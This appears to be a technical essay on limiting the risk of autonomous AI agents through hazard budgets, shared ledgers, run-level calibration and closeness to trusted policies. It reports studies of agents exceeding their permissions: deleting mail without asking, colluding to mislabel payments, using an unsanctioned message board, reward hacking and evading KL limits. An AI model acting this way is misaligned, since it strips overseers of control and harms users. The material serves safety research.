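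(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₖ),

and its logarithm is a sum. The gatekeeper can therefore charge −ln(1 − hₜ) for each action. For 10,000 actions with a hazard of 10⁻⁵ each, the charges total 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 1 − e^−0.1, or about 9.5%. To keep the chance below 1%, the gatekeeper would have to stop after 1,005 actions.

This works even if hazards depend on what happened earlier in the run, as long as the charges total at most H in every possible history. To see why, we can give each run a weight that starts at 1. At each step, we divide the weight by 1 − hₜ if the run survives and set it to zero if the disaster happens. The run survives the step with probability 1 − hₜ, so the average weight stays at 1. A run that survives to the end has a weight of at most e^H, so for the average to be 1, the chance of surviving to the end must be at least e^−H.

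Like privacy loss, this charge is the logarithm of a probability, and it adds exactly if we condition on the history. But a data holder can calculate ε because it chooses the noise, while a gatekeeper has to estimate the hazard. To show from trials alone, with 95% confidence, that a hazard is below 10⁻⁵, the gatekeeper would need about 300,000 independent trials without a disaster, under conditions like those of real use.

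One rule in *CENTRY* divides the total allowed chance of failure equally among three components of risk at each step. If the total is 5% over 100 steps, each share is 1 in 6,000, and the estimated probability plus its possible error must fit within that share. An estimator that could be off by 1 in 1,000 would exceed the share even if it estimated the probability as zero.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI development as a whole. Its baseline model gives a 75% chance of catastrophe if nobody slows development, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39. A year of safety research at the model's standard rate multiplies later hazards by about 0.36. If that reduction applied to the whole 1.39, the total would fall to 0.50 and the chance of catastrophe to 39%. The hazards are modelling assumptions, so the example is more useful for showing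 how the accounting works than for estimating the danger.

### Hazards that don't fall

Any fixed lifetime budget for disaster eventually runs out unless the hazard keeps falling fast enough. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding lower bound in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*. If the hazard is at least ε at each of n opportunities, whatever the history, the chance of a violation is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, again without assuming independence. If the opportunities never end, a violation is certain whenever the lower limits on the hazards add up to infinity. A violation is therefore still certain if the hazard starts at 1% and falls to 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on. Falling to 1/4%, 1/9%, 1/16% and so on is fast enough, because those hazards add up to less than 1.65% over all time.

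Their experiments also show how much a hazard can depend on history. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to clean out an inbox but to ask before deleting anything. After many unrelated exchanges, the user asks for another clean-up without repeating the rule, and the agent deletes emails without asking. Shen and colleagues tested 103 such scenarios with no attacker involved. GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely 1.0% of the time when the latest request repeated the rule, and 12.4% of the time when the rule appeared only in a long earlier conversation. A gatekeeper that used the first figure to budget for the deletion would have deducted about a twelfth of the right amount.

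Unsafe completions fell to zero in five repetitions of the tests after a guard was added to the agent. The guard restores old rules to the agent's instructions and checks its actions before they take effect. This is encouraging, but a few hundred clean runs are too few to distinguish a hazard of one in a thousand from one in a million.

A limit on the hazard of each step is easier to state than a budget. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers defining an agent as safe if its hazard never exceeds a chosen level, and argues that such a guarantee is either extremely resource-intensive to establish or easy to cheat. Even a reliable limit of 10⁻⁵ per step would allow a 9.5% chance of disaster over 10,000 steps, so somebody would still have to limit the number of steps.

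### Nine free orders and an expensive tenth

Suppose the firm caps expected harm at £3,000 and would be fined £10,000 if a tenth order of paper blocked the stockroom's fire exit. Suppose also that, for each order, the gatekeeper counts only the harm that would follow if ordering stopped there. It counts no harm for the first nine orders and £10,000 for the tenth, so it blocks the tenth and expected harm stays within the cap.

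Just before that, the firm is one order away from the fine and the budget is still unspent. If the supplier delivers an extra order by mistake, or a second agent with its own budget places one, the firm is fined even though the first agent has used none of its budget. A true estimate of expected harm would have counted this possibility against some of the earlier orders. To do that, the gatekeeper has to forecast what other people and agents will do, as well as what this agent will do next.

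The forecast can change the charges a great deal. Suppose that after each order there is a fixed chance that another will follow, and that the gatekeeper charges each order for the rise in the expected fine:

| Chance that another order follows | Charge for the 1st order | Charge for the 9th | Charge for the 10th | Orders allowed by a £3,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | £0 | £0 | £10,000 | 9 |
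| 50% | £10 | £2,500 | £5,000 | 8 |
| 80% | £268 | £1,600 | £2,000 | 5 |

If the agent stops after five orders, the expected fine drops to zero, but the charges for those orders still count against the budget unless the gatekeeper refunds them. The forecast also depends on what the gatekeeper will do. If it will certainly block the tenth order and nobody else can place one, the first nine are harmless and shouldn't use any of the budget.

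Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, makes this dependence explicit. The amount an action takes from the budget, which Chen calls a toll, is the risk if the agent takes the action minus the risk if it takes a safe default, such as saving a draft. Both risks depend on how the agent is assumed to act afterwards. Chen says the toll isn't unique, because it has a definite value only after someone has fixed the default, the later behaviour, the measure of risk, the scope of the budget and the possible models of the environment.

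Chen proves that if the gatekeeper's estimates are all high enough with probability 1 − δ, then with that probability the true tolls of approved actions total no more than the budget, counting negative tolls as zero. Whether this limits harm depends on what the tolls assume the agent will do later. If they measure average loss and assume that the agent takes the safe default from then on, their expected total is at least the expected extra harm compared with always taking the default.

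Under a different assumption, the tolls can miss the harm completely. Suppose the agent has 15 chances to order paper, and each toll is calculated as if the agent will order at every later chance. Skipping any one order would still leave 14, which is enough to block the exit. Each order therefore has a toll of zero, and the agent places all 15 without using any of the budget. Chen describes the theorem as a guarantee about the accounts and leaves any claim about better outcomes to experiments.

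Another method in the same paper doesn't need a forecast for each action. The gatekeeper tracks total exposure, here the number of orders n, and charges each action for how much it raises some function of that total. With the function £100 × n², the first order costs £100, the ninth £1,700 and the tenth £1,900, and all ten cost £10,000. The total is the same if the agent splits one large order into many small ones. This is a good way to make a budget tighten before a threshold, although someone still has to choose how steeply the charges rise. It works only if the danger depends on the running total, so it wouldn't work for the read and the email, where the sequence matters. It also wouldn't work if the agent could spread its purchases over several accounts with separate budgets.

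### Charging for a bad case instead of the average

Organisations that worry about large losses may prefer to charge for a bad case. A common choice is the 95% quantile, the smallest amount that the loss stays within at least 95% of the time. Banks call this value-at-risk. But adding these charges can hide the large losses they are meant to cover.

Suppose an action has a 4% chance of losing £100 and otherwise loses nothing. The 95% quantile of its loss is zero, because it loses nothing 96% of the time. Two independent actions like this have a 92.16% chance (0.96²) of losing nothing, which is below 95%, so the quantile for the pair is £100. A gatekeeper that subtracted each action's own quantile from a budget could approve any number of them without reducing the budget. After 50, the chance of having lost at least £100 would be 87%.

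Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, works better. It is £80 for each of these actions and about £103 for the pair, less than the £160 you get by adding the two separately. For actions fixed in advance, the combined expected shortfall is never more than the sum of the separate ones.

Chen warns that this can fail when the gatekeeper recalculates the figure during a run. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two actions the agent takes. One loses £10 for certain, and the other loses £200 with a probability of 0.25%. Each has an expected shortfall of £10, so the charge is £10 whichever way the coin lands. But before the toss, the worst 5% of cases include all the £200 losses and some of the £10 ones, so the expected shortfall is £14.75. The gatekeeper can avoid this mismatch by using a risk measure calculated backwards from the last step, so that each step's figure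 includes the risk of later steps. Plain averages have this property automatically.

Quantiles can also work if the gatekeeper budgets the chance of being wrong. Chen's *Insuring Every Action* sets aside a reserve for each action that covers the loss except with some small probability. If these probabilities add up to at most 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every reserve is sufficient, and therefore that their total is too. Each of the two actions above could have a 2.5% chance of exceeding its reserve, which would then have to be £100. For 1,000 actions with equal shares, each reserve would have to be sufficient 99.995% of the time, which takes a lot of data to establish.

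The reserve needed also varies widely with the kind of work. Chen tested the system on database changes, customer refunds, and recorded retail and airline tasks. The reserve needed for the system to release half of the agent's proposed authority ranged from 289 to 6,457 units, a factor of 22, so a firm couldn't sensibly copy its cap from another firm's agent.

For some harms, only the worst moment matters. Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, consider a drone that several AI agents steer in turn through different rooms, where the loss measures how close the drone came to an obstacle. The loss for the whole flight is the largest loss in any room. If the overall limit on the chance of coming too close is 5%, four agents can have 1.25% each, and the distances don't have to be added. Shabadi and Alur's method searches for the best way to divide the 5%, since a difficult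 room may need a larger share. Counting only the largest loss suits safety margins but not money, because four moderate financial losses can add up to a serious one.

### One budget for a thousand agents

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) shows how a shared ledger can limit total losses when it charges the right amount for each order. In its simulation, a firm has 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, and is willing to risk $250,000 in a trading day. A sudden price rise gives every agent good reason to buy at once. After cancellations and refunds, the firm loses 25% of an order's value on average. The ledger charges 52% of the order's value, the 95% quantile of the loss, and refuses any order that would take total charges past $250,000.

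With separate checks on each agent, the firm exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. The factor rose to 9.7 with 200 agents and 48 with 1,000, although every agent obeyed its own rules. With the shared ledger and correct charges, no run exceeded the limit, and actual losses averaged about 48% of the limit regardless of the number of agents. The ledger also worked better than a circuit breaker that halts all the agents once losses reach the limit. When loss reports reached the breaker late, losses had grown to 2.2 times the limit by then.

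The ledger allowed all the routine orders before the price rise, but only 14% of the extra purchases during it.

Adding quantiles was safe in this simulation because each charge was about twice the average loss, which satisfies the condition of the expected-harm theorem. In the example of a 4% chance of losing £100, the quantile is zero and the average is £4, so the condition fails. The same condition explains much of what went wrong when Mohammadi and Bindschaedler changed the prices:

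| Change to the simulation | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Charges cut by half | 32% |
| The price rise also cuts the average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same, but the ledger raises its charges a tenth of the way into the price rise | 39% |
| Colluding agents label final payments as refundable | 77% |

When the average recovery falls to 25%, the average loss is 75% of an order, well above the charge of 52%. In the second row, the charge is halved to 26%, but that is still just above the average loss of 25%, so by the theorem the average loss stays within the budget. Even so, nearly a third of individual runs went over budget.

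Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore separate two guarantees. The ledger limits the total of declared charges even if those charges are wrong, provided that it identifies the agents correctly and they can't use the same allowance twice. It limits actual losses only if the charges are accurate and account for shared causes.

Shared causes seem to be common. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. When the same planted instruction appeared in different runs, it led to the same kind of external action in 84% of them on average. A ledger that treated those actions as unrelated would have the right average only if each charge already included the chance of an attack.

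### Budgeting whole runs

An organisation with many similar runs can avoid pricing individual actions. Yu and colleagues do this in G-CARB, using 984 logged AgentDojo runs for each of two language models. A simple scorer rates the risk of each proposed action between 0 and 1, and the gate ends the run at the first action whose score exceeds a threshold. They replay the logs with different thresholds and choose the most permissive one that satisfies

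(1 + number of runs with harm) / (1 + number of runs) ≤ the budget.

With 492 runs for setting the threshold and a budget of 5%, at most 23 of those runs may contain harm. The method adds 1 to the number of harmful runs to allow for the possibility that the next run is harmful. It then guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future runs contain harm. It doesn't matter how actions within a run affect each other, because the method only records whether the run as a whole did harm.

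At the looser of its two settings, the per-action gate described earlier had harm rates of only 2.7% and 4.4% for the two models by its own measure, but harm occurred in 13.3% and 22.5% of their runs. The gates calibrated on whole runs kept the average share of harmful runs within the budget, but they could also prevent a lot of useful work. With a 5% budget, they stopped nearly every run of the model Qwen3-14B.

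The guarantee requires future runs to be exchangeable with the logged ones, meaning roughly that new runs come from the same mix as the old ones. A new model or an attacker who adapts to the gate would break this assumption. Even when the assumption holds, the average can hide a dangerous kind of task. If a tenth of the runs involve payroll, and half of those leak but no others do, the overall rate is only 5%.

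With n logged runs, the method also can't certify a budget smaller than 1 in n + 1. To limit harm to one run in 100,000, the firm would need at least 99,999 logged runs. The method therefore works well for budgeting leaks that happen every week but poorly for rare disasters.

### Limiting the number of attempts

For an agent that keeps retrying a task, the gatekeeper can turn a hazard into a limit on attempts. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models each attempt as having four possible results. The agent finishes the task, stops safely, does something outside its permitted scope, or tries again. If the chance of each is constant, with e for going out of scope and h for the first three together, the chance of going out of scope within K attempts is

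(e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ].

Suppose that on each attempt, an agent has a 9% chance of finishing, a 0.9% chance of stopping safely and a 0.1% chance of going out of scope. Then h is 10%, and the total chance of going out of scope cannot exceed 1%, however many attempts the agent makes. If the task turns out to be impossible, the chance of finishing is zero and h falls to 1%. The total can now reach 10%, because each attempt is as risky as before but the agent is likely to make more of them. To keep the total below 1%, the gatekeeper must stop the agent after ten attempts.

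In practice, the hazard may well rise too. Bouke cites an OpenAI report on an evaluation in which agents improvised a message board they weren't supposed to have. The 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. By Bouke's calculation, agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. A gatekeeper that measured its hazards on solvable tasks would have set the limit far too high.

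Running several agents adds another uncertainty. If each of 50 agents has a 1% chance of going out of scope, the chance that at least one does is 39% if they are independent. If they share a model or a task, that chance could be anywhere from 1% to 50%.

### Getting prices from past records

An insurer normally sets prices from past claims, but most records of AI agents leave out what a gatekeeper needs. Bouke examined 102 safety evaluations and found that none reported everything needed to estimate all the hazards in the model. 79 of them didn't distinguish agents that ran out of attempts from agents that failed.

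Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, measured how missing details in an agent's logs affect estimates of the harm that would remain under a stricter gate. If a log records that harm occurred but not when, nobody can tell whether the gate would have stopped the run before the harm. Leaving out the timing raised the amount of harm they had to allow for by a factor of up to 2.5. A gatekeeper that counted this higher figure against the same budget would be safe, but at a factor of 2.5 it could approve only 40% as many actions.

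More data of the same kind doesn't always help. Zhao and colleagues also considered gates that refuse an action and let the agent try something else. They couldn't tell from a log of 7,200 runs whether either of two such gates was acceptable, because the original agent had never been refused. So they saved the state of the test system, restarted it where the new gate would have refused, and watched what the agent did next. This led to the same decisions as live tests, with half as many calls to the agent. The method needs a system that testers can copy and restart, such as a software sandbox, and they can rarely do that with a firm's suppliers or staff.

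## Can closeness to a trusted policy stand in for a limit on harm?

A gatekeeper can avoid estimating the harm of each action by limiting how differently the AI behaves from a trusted policy whose own risk is acceptably low. For the office agent, the trusted policy might be the way an experienced clerk works, or an older system the firm has used for years without serious trouble. The gatekeeper then only has to compare how likely the AI and the trusted policy are to take each action. Of the proposed substitutes for a harm budget, this is mathematically the closest to privacy loss.

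### Why the environment cancels

Suppose an agent takes an action a₁, observes o₁, takes another action a₂, and so on. Write π for the AI's policy, τ for the trusted policy, and "env" for the probability of each observation given everything before it. The probability of a history under the AI is

π(a₁) × env(o₁ | a₁) × π(a₂ | a₁, o₁) × env(o₂ | a₁, o₁, a₂) × …

Under the trusted policy, τ replaces π and the environment's factors stay the same. They cancel when we divide one probability by the other, so the log-likelihood ratio of the history is

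ln [π(a₁) / τ(a₁)] + ln [π(a₂ | a₁, o₁) / τ(a₂ | a₁, o₁)] + …

The log-likelihood ratio between the agent's policy and the trusted policy is a sum with one term per action. Suppose the trusted policy is that of a clerk who attaches a private file to one outside email in 10,000, and the agent does so in one in 2,000. Attaching the file then adds ln 5, or about 1.6, to the sum for any history that includes it, whatever the recipient does with the file. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same fact, that an agent can know exactly how likely each policy is to take an action even though it may not know how the world will respond.

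The max-divergence between the two policies is the largest value of this sum over all possible histories. If it is at most B, no history is more than e^B times as probable under the AI as under the trusted policy. By the same argument as for neighbouring datasets, any harm that is never negative then satisfies

expected harm under the AI ≤ e^B × expected harm under the trusted policy.

The bound holds whether or not harms add up. It covers leaks that require both a read and an email, damage that appears months later, and kinds of harm that nobody has thought of.

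The gatekeeper can enforce the limit with the plain filter from differential privacy. Before each action, it finds the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities for any action the AI might take, and subtracts the logarithm of that ratio from what remains of B. If too little remains to subtract it, the trusted policy takes over, which uses no more of B.

The environment's factors cancel only if the environment responds to the actions and not to who took them. The factors may differ between the two cases if suppliers treat an email differently because they know an AI wrote it, or if an attacker has studied this particular AI and knows which messages confuse it.

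### Quantilizers

An early design of this kind is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, gives the example of an AI that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the trusted policy's possible actions by how well they serve the stated goal and picks at random from the top fraction q.

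Suppose a trusted trader has 1,000 equally likely ways to invest. A quantilizer with q = 10% picks at random from the 100 with the highest predicted profit. The trader picks each of those 100 with probability 1 in 1,000, and the quantilizer picks each with probability 1 in 100, so the max-divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3. If the trader would cause a crash with probability one in a million, the quantilizer would cause one with probability at most one in 100,000, even if all the dangerous investments are among those 100.

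*When to use quantilization* argues that this may be a sensible assumption about mistakes because people who write down a goal may forget some possible failures, but they shouldn't forget the ones they often commit themselves. It also credits V Kosoy with the argument that, in Taylor's original setting, quantilizing gives the best available guarantee on the outcome's true value.

Repeating the choice every day can greatly weaken the guarantee. Suppose 10% of the trader's options each day are risky, and ten risky days in a row would crash the market. If the trader picks independently each day, the chance of a crash over ten days is one in ten billion. But if the risky options are also the most profitable, a quantilizer with q = 10% picks one every day and is certain to cause the crash. Each day it is at most 10 times as likely as the trader to pick a risky option, but over ten days those factors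 multiply to ten billion.

If each risky trade lost £100 regardless of the others, the expected loss over the ten days would rise only from £100 to £1,000. A daily limit is therefore enough when harms add up, but not when the harm from one trade depends on the others.

The remedy is to quantilize over whole plans. Picking from the top 10% of ten-day plans keeps the chance of a crash to at most one in a billion. A later version for sequential decisions subtracts a multiple of e^D from the agent's expected reward, where D is the max-divergence between the states the agent visits and those the trusted policy visits. A computer can efficiently find the best policy under this penalty if the environment is finite and completely described.

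### What a budget of 6.9 nats allows

Closeness can be measured in ways other than max-divergence, and the choice matters a lot for rare disasters. Suppose the trusted policy has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster over a whole run, and the budget is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. (Nats are the units of natural logarithms, as bits are of base-2 logarithms.) Under max-divergence, the AI's chance of disaster is at most 1,000 times the trusted policy's, or one in a million.

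The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average likelihood ratio, taken under the AI's policy. If the AI causes a disaster with probability p, the ratio in those cases is p/10⁻⁹, so they add p²/10⁻⁹ to the average. The budget allows an average of 1,000, so p can be as high as √(1000 × 10⁻⁹), or one in 1,000.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so it responds much less to large ratios. An AI that causes the disaster 36.5% of the time has a log-likelihood ratio of 19.7 when it does so and −0.45 when it doesn't. The average, weighted by probability, is 6.9, which is within the budget.

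| Measure of closeness | Chance of disaster allowed by 6.9 nats | Budget needed to guarantee one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Max-divergence | 1 in a million | 6.9 nats |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 1 in 1,000 | About 0.001 nats |
| KL divergence | 36.5% | About 0.000006 nats |

These are worst cases, and an AI with no incentive to cause the disaster may never come close to them. But an AI that pursues a badly specified goal might have that incentive.

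KL divergence is nevertheless the usual choice for language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to score highly on it. They reduce the score by a penalty for the new model's KL divergence from the original, so that training for a high score doesn't change the model too much. This penalty is easy to calculate during training.

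### The price in usefulness

Splitting the 6.9 nats equally over 1,000 actions gives each action 0.0069 nats, so the AI can make any action at most 0.7% more likely than it is under the trusted policy. Suppose the office agent places 1,000 orders, each with a choice of two suppliers, one £20 cheaper than the other. The clerk picks the cheaper one half the time. The agent can raise this to about 50.35%, which saves the firm £69 in total compared with the clerk's choices. Always picking the cheaper supplier would save £10,000.

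The gatekeeper can let the agent use the budget unevenly. Always picking the cheaper supplier takes ln 2, or 0.69, from the budget per order, so the agent can do this nine times, saving £90, before it has to follow the clerk.

The limit is less restrictive if the trusted policy is already good. If the clerk picks the cheaper supplier 99% of the time, the agent can pick it with certainty for 687 orders. But then the firm has less to gain from the agent.

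Advanced composition, the tighter way of adding up privacy losses, gives the agent about five times as much freedom in each action as before, though the agent still behaves very much like the clerk. If it may not raise or lower the probability of any action by more than about 3.7%, the total stays within 6.9 nats except for a δ of one in a million. The δ adds directly to the chance of disaster, making it two in a million.

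The firm could also exempt choices it knows are harmless, such as which of two reputable suppliers to use. Most firms would probably do this, but it requires the judgements about harm that the comparison was meant to avoid.

### Outcomes with heavy tails

A small KL divergence doesn't always limit the average loss. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for any heavy-tailed distribution, there is another that is arbitrarily close to it in KL divergence but has an arbitrarily large average. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially.

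Suppose that under the trusted policy, the chance of losing more than £t is 1/t² for every t above 1. The average loss is then £2. If the AI raises the chance of losing more than £1 million from one in a trillion to one in 1,000, the average loss rises by about £2,000, but the KL divergence from the trusted policy is only 0.02 nats. If the AI instead raises the chance of losing more than £1 billion from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in a million, the average rises by about the same amount, but the KL divergence is only 0.00003 nats. By moving to even larger and rarer losses, the AI can make the KL divergence arbitrarily small while still adding about £2,000 to the average loss.

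When the trusted policy's losses have a heavy tail, another policy can have a much higher average loss while staying close to it in KL divergence. This is because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how rare an outcome was under the trusted policy, and with a heavy tail that logarithm grows more slowly than the loss. With a light tail, it grows at least in proportion to the loss. For example, if the trusted policy's chance of losing more than £t were e^(−t/2), its average loss would be £2, and raising that average by £2,000 would take more than 990 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in general, limiting KL divergence limits the average loss when the tail is light.

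Max-divergence doesn't have this problem. A budget of 0.02 nats would keep the average loss below £2.05 with either kind of tail.

Kwa and colleagues mainly study errors in reward models. If the errors have heavy tails, a policy can earn an enormous average reward by very occasionally producing an answer that the reward model scores far too highly, while staying close to the original model and being no more useful than it. If the errors have light tails and are independent of the answer's true quality, the best policy under a weak enough KL penalty can be as useful as you like.

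To see which case is more realistic, they tested two open reward models. One of these, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal, which means a light tail. On 30,000 random strings of tokens, the tail was less clear for Starling but looked light for the other model. They also searched for strings that Starling scored especially highly. Using the best one 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so a KL penalty would strongly discourage this kind of exploitation here.

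Kwa and colleagues qualify both results. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the errors probably depend on quality. On the other hand, the bad policies in the proof are only one family of high-scoring policies, and training might never find them. A reward with a fixed maximum also rules out unlimited gains. A harm budget depends on whether the harms themselves have heavy tails, which can't be determined by testing reward models.

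### Small changes and distant states

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which is the average likelihood ratio minus 1. Chi-squared divergence and the Rényi divergence of order 2 can therefore be calculated from each other. An outcome that becomes 1,000 times as likely enters the average as 6.9 in KL divergence and as nearly 1,000 in chi-squared divergence.

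Laidlaw and colleagues study reward hacking, where an AI does well by a proxy for the designers' goal but badly by the goal itself. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r under the trusted policy. If we measure both gains in standard deviations under the trusted policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)].

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.5. If the divergence is 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so the AI may have made things worse. This guarantee holds only if the rewards have finite standard deviations, and the heavy-tailed losses in the previous example do not.

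The divergence in this formula compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. The usual penalty in RLHF compares only the actions, averaged over time. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a proxy reward that took the cost of insulin into account. The AI learned to give slightly smaller doses, each fairly normal for the trusted policy, but the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. A limit on the average divergence per dose can miss these small differences, which a limit on the total over the whole treatment would count.

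In this simulation, comparing states helped much more than switching to chi-squared:

| Training method | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Trusted policy, no further training | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −74.8 |
| KL penalty on states and actions | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −47.6 |
| Training on the true reward | −43.4 |

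For a language model trained by RLHF, comparing states is equivalent to comparing actions, because the model gives one answer and stops. In this setting, the chi-squared penalty did slightly better than the KL penalty, with a true reward of 16.94 compared with 16.81. The original model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16.

Comparing states can also leave an AI more freedom, because it may act quite differently from the trusted policy as long as it ends up in similar situations. But the environment's transition probabilities no longer cancel out of the comparison, so Laidlaw and colleagues have to train a second network to estimate how the two policies' states differ. The guarantee then depends on how accurate that estimate is.

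### When the reference is an imitation

Nobody can look up the exact probability that a clerk would send a given email, so the reference is usually a model trained to imitate people. Closeness to that model may be a poor guide to closeness to the people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this with a simple example in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. Suppose the clerks never delete the firm's backups, but the imitator gives this a probability of 1%. The KL divergence from the clerks to the imitator is only 0.01 nats, which is good by the usual training standard. An agent that deletes the backups 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the clerks.

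Max-divergence doesn't solve this. With a budget of 6.9 nats, an agent could raise the imitator's 1% to certainty.

Cohen and colleagues then prove that the problem persists even for an ideal imitator with a lot of data. Their imitator considers every computer program that could be producing the clerks' actions. It gives shorter programs a higher prior probability, halving it for each extra bit, and updates these probabilities as it watches the clerks.

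The proof concerns an event that has never happened before, such as the first email from a new regulator. For each program that the imitator considers, there is another that behaves identically until this event and then pursues the agent's goal almost perfectly. If describing the switch takes Δ extra bits, the second program's prior is at least 2^−Δ times the first's. Both programs make the same predictions until the event, so no amount of earlier data can favour one over the other. After the event, the imitator must therefore give at least 2^−Δ of its total weight to programs that pursue the goal.

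An agent that waits for the event and then pursues the goal almost perfectly diverges from the imitator by at most about Δ bits in total, however long it runs. The same argument limits the likelihood ratio for every possible sequence of actions, so the bound holds for max-divergence as well as KL divergence.

More data helps only by making the remaining unprecedented events more complicated to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They point out that developers of self-driving cars keep meeting new road conditions despite their huge datasets.

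The theorem is worrying if the agent's goal is slightly wrong and pursuing it almost perfectly would be dangerous. It doesn't show that every budget fails, since a budget of 6.9 nats is about ten bits, and a program that can search for a near-perfect plan presumably takes more than ten bits to describe. But a budget large enough for useful work over many actions could easily exceed Δ.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model that imitates human text. They trained a copy to play a teacher in a conversation and rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded. A separate Mixtral model wrote those replies. The teacher had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, measured from the original model.

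With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then gave empty replies too, which the scoring system treated as neutral and gave half marks. Empty replies were unlikely at first, so the teacher used much of its budget on the first few. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more empty replies, so continuing to give them used very little of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less consistently.

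A policy that always stayed silent would be within 10 nats of the human conversations only if the teacher was silent in at least one in about 22,000 of them. Cohen and colleagues doubt that silence is that common, so the teacher was probably further from people than from the model that imitated them. When they made the conversations longer but kept the total budget the same, empty replies were at least as frequent, although the average divergence per token was lower. They conclude that developers should limit the total divergence. In pairwise comparisons judged by GPT-3.5-turbo, the original model beat the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time and the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time.

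This supports the idea that an agent can use a small budget to push an imitator into a simple pattern. It doesn't confirm the whole theorem, because silence isn't a sophisticated plan for getting the most reward, and Cohen and colleagues say so. They also left out one of the four 10-nat runs because the agent hadn't learned to get much reward.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the clerks and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. If three models put the chance of deleting the backups at 5%, 2% and 0%, the imitator uses 0%. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. As long as the set includes the correct model, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the clerks would. Any limit on divergence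 from the imitator then also limits divergence from the clerks.

The cubes of the probabilities of asking for help add up to a finite number over all time, so requests become rarer but may never stop. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t satisfies this condition and would produce about 200 requests in the first 10,000 steps. More seriously, nobody knows how to build such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest training several models and taking the minimum, but are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same thing. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman AI can do.

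### Setting the limit from data

The factor e^B is for the worst case, in which the AI favours exactly the actions that cause harm. Prinster and colleagues use records of the trusted policy to check whether it does. For each recorded action, they know how much harm followed and how likely each policy was to take it. If the AI is three times as likely as the trusted policy to take an action, they count the harm from that action three times. The average of these weighted harms estimates the harm the AI would do, without anyone having to run it.

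The method starts with an AI almost identical to the trusted policy and gradually lets it differ more. At each stage, the method estimates the harm and adds an allowance for one unseen case with the worst possible result. It stops before the total exceeds a chosen limit α.

Picking the loosest setting that looks safe would normally introduce a bias, because some settings look safe by luck. Prinster and colleagues prove that if the worst possible harm is L, the true expected harm is at most

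α + s × (the larger of α and L − α),

where s measures how much the chosen setting would change, in relative terms, if one record were replaced by another.

The method limits how much the AI differs from the trusted policy by capping the AI's probabilities at a multiple of the trusted policy's, then scaling them up so that they add to 1. This scaling can undo part of the cap. Suppose the trusted policy picks suppliers A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the AI would pick them with 10%, 10% and 80%. A cap of twice the trusted policy's probability lowers C to 20%. The total is then 40%, so scaling gives 25%, 25% and 50%. The AI is now five times as likely as the trusted policy to pick C, despite the cap of two. The guarantee allows for this because the weights in the harm estimate use the final probabilities, but a gatekeeper that relied on the cap alone would underestimate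 how much more likely the AI is to pick C.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulation of biomolecular design, and proposing one that broke the design rules counted as harm. More than 80% of proposals soon broke the rules without the method, while the rate stayed at the chosen limit with it. Limits somewhat above 60% led to slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer tests.

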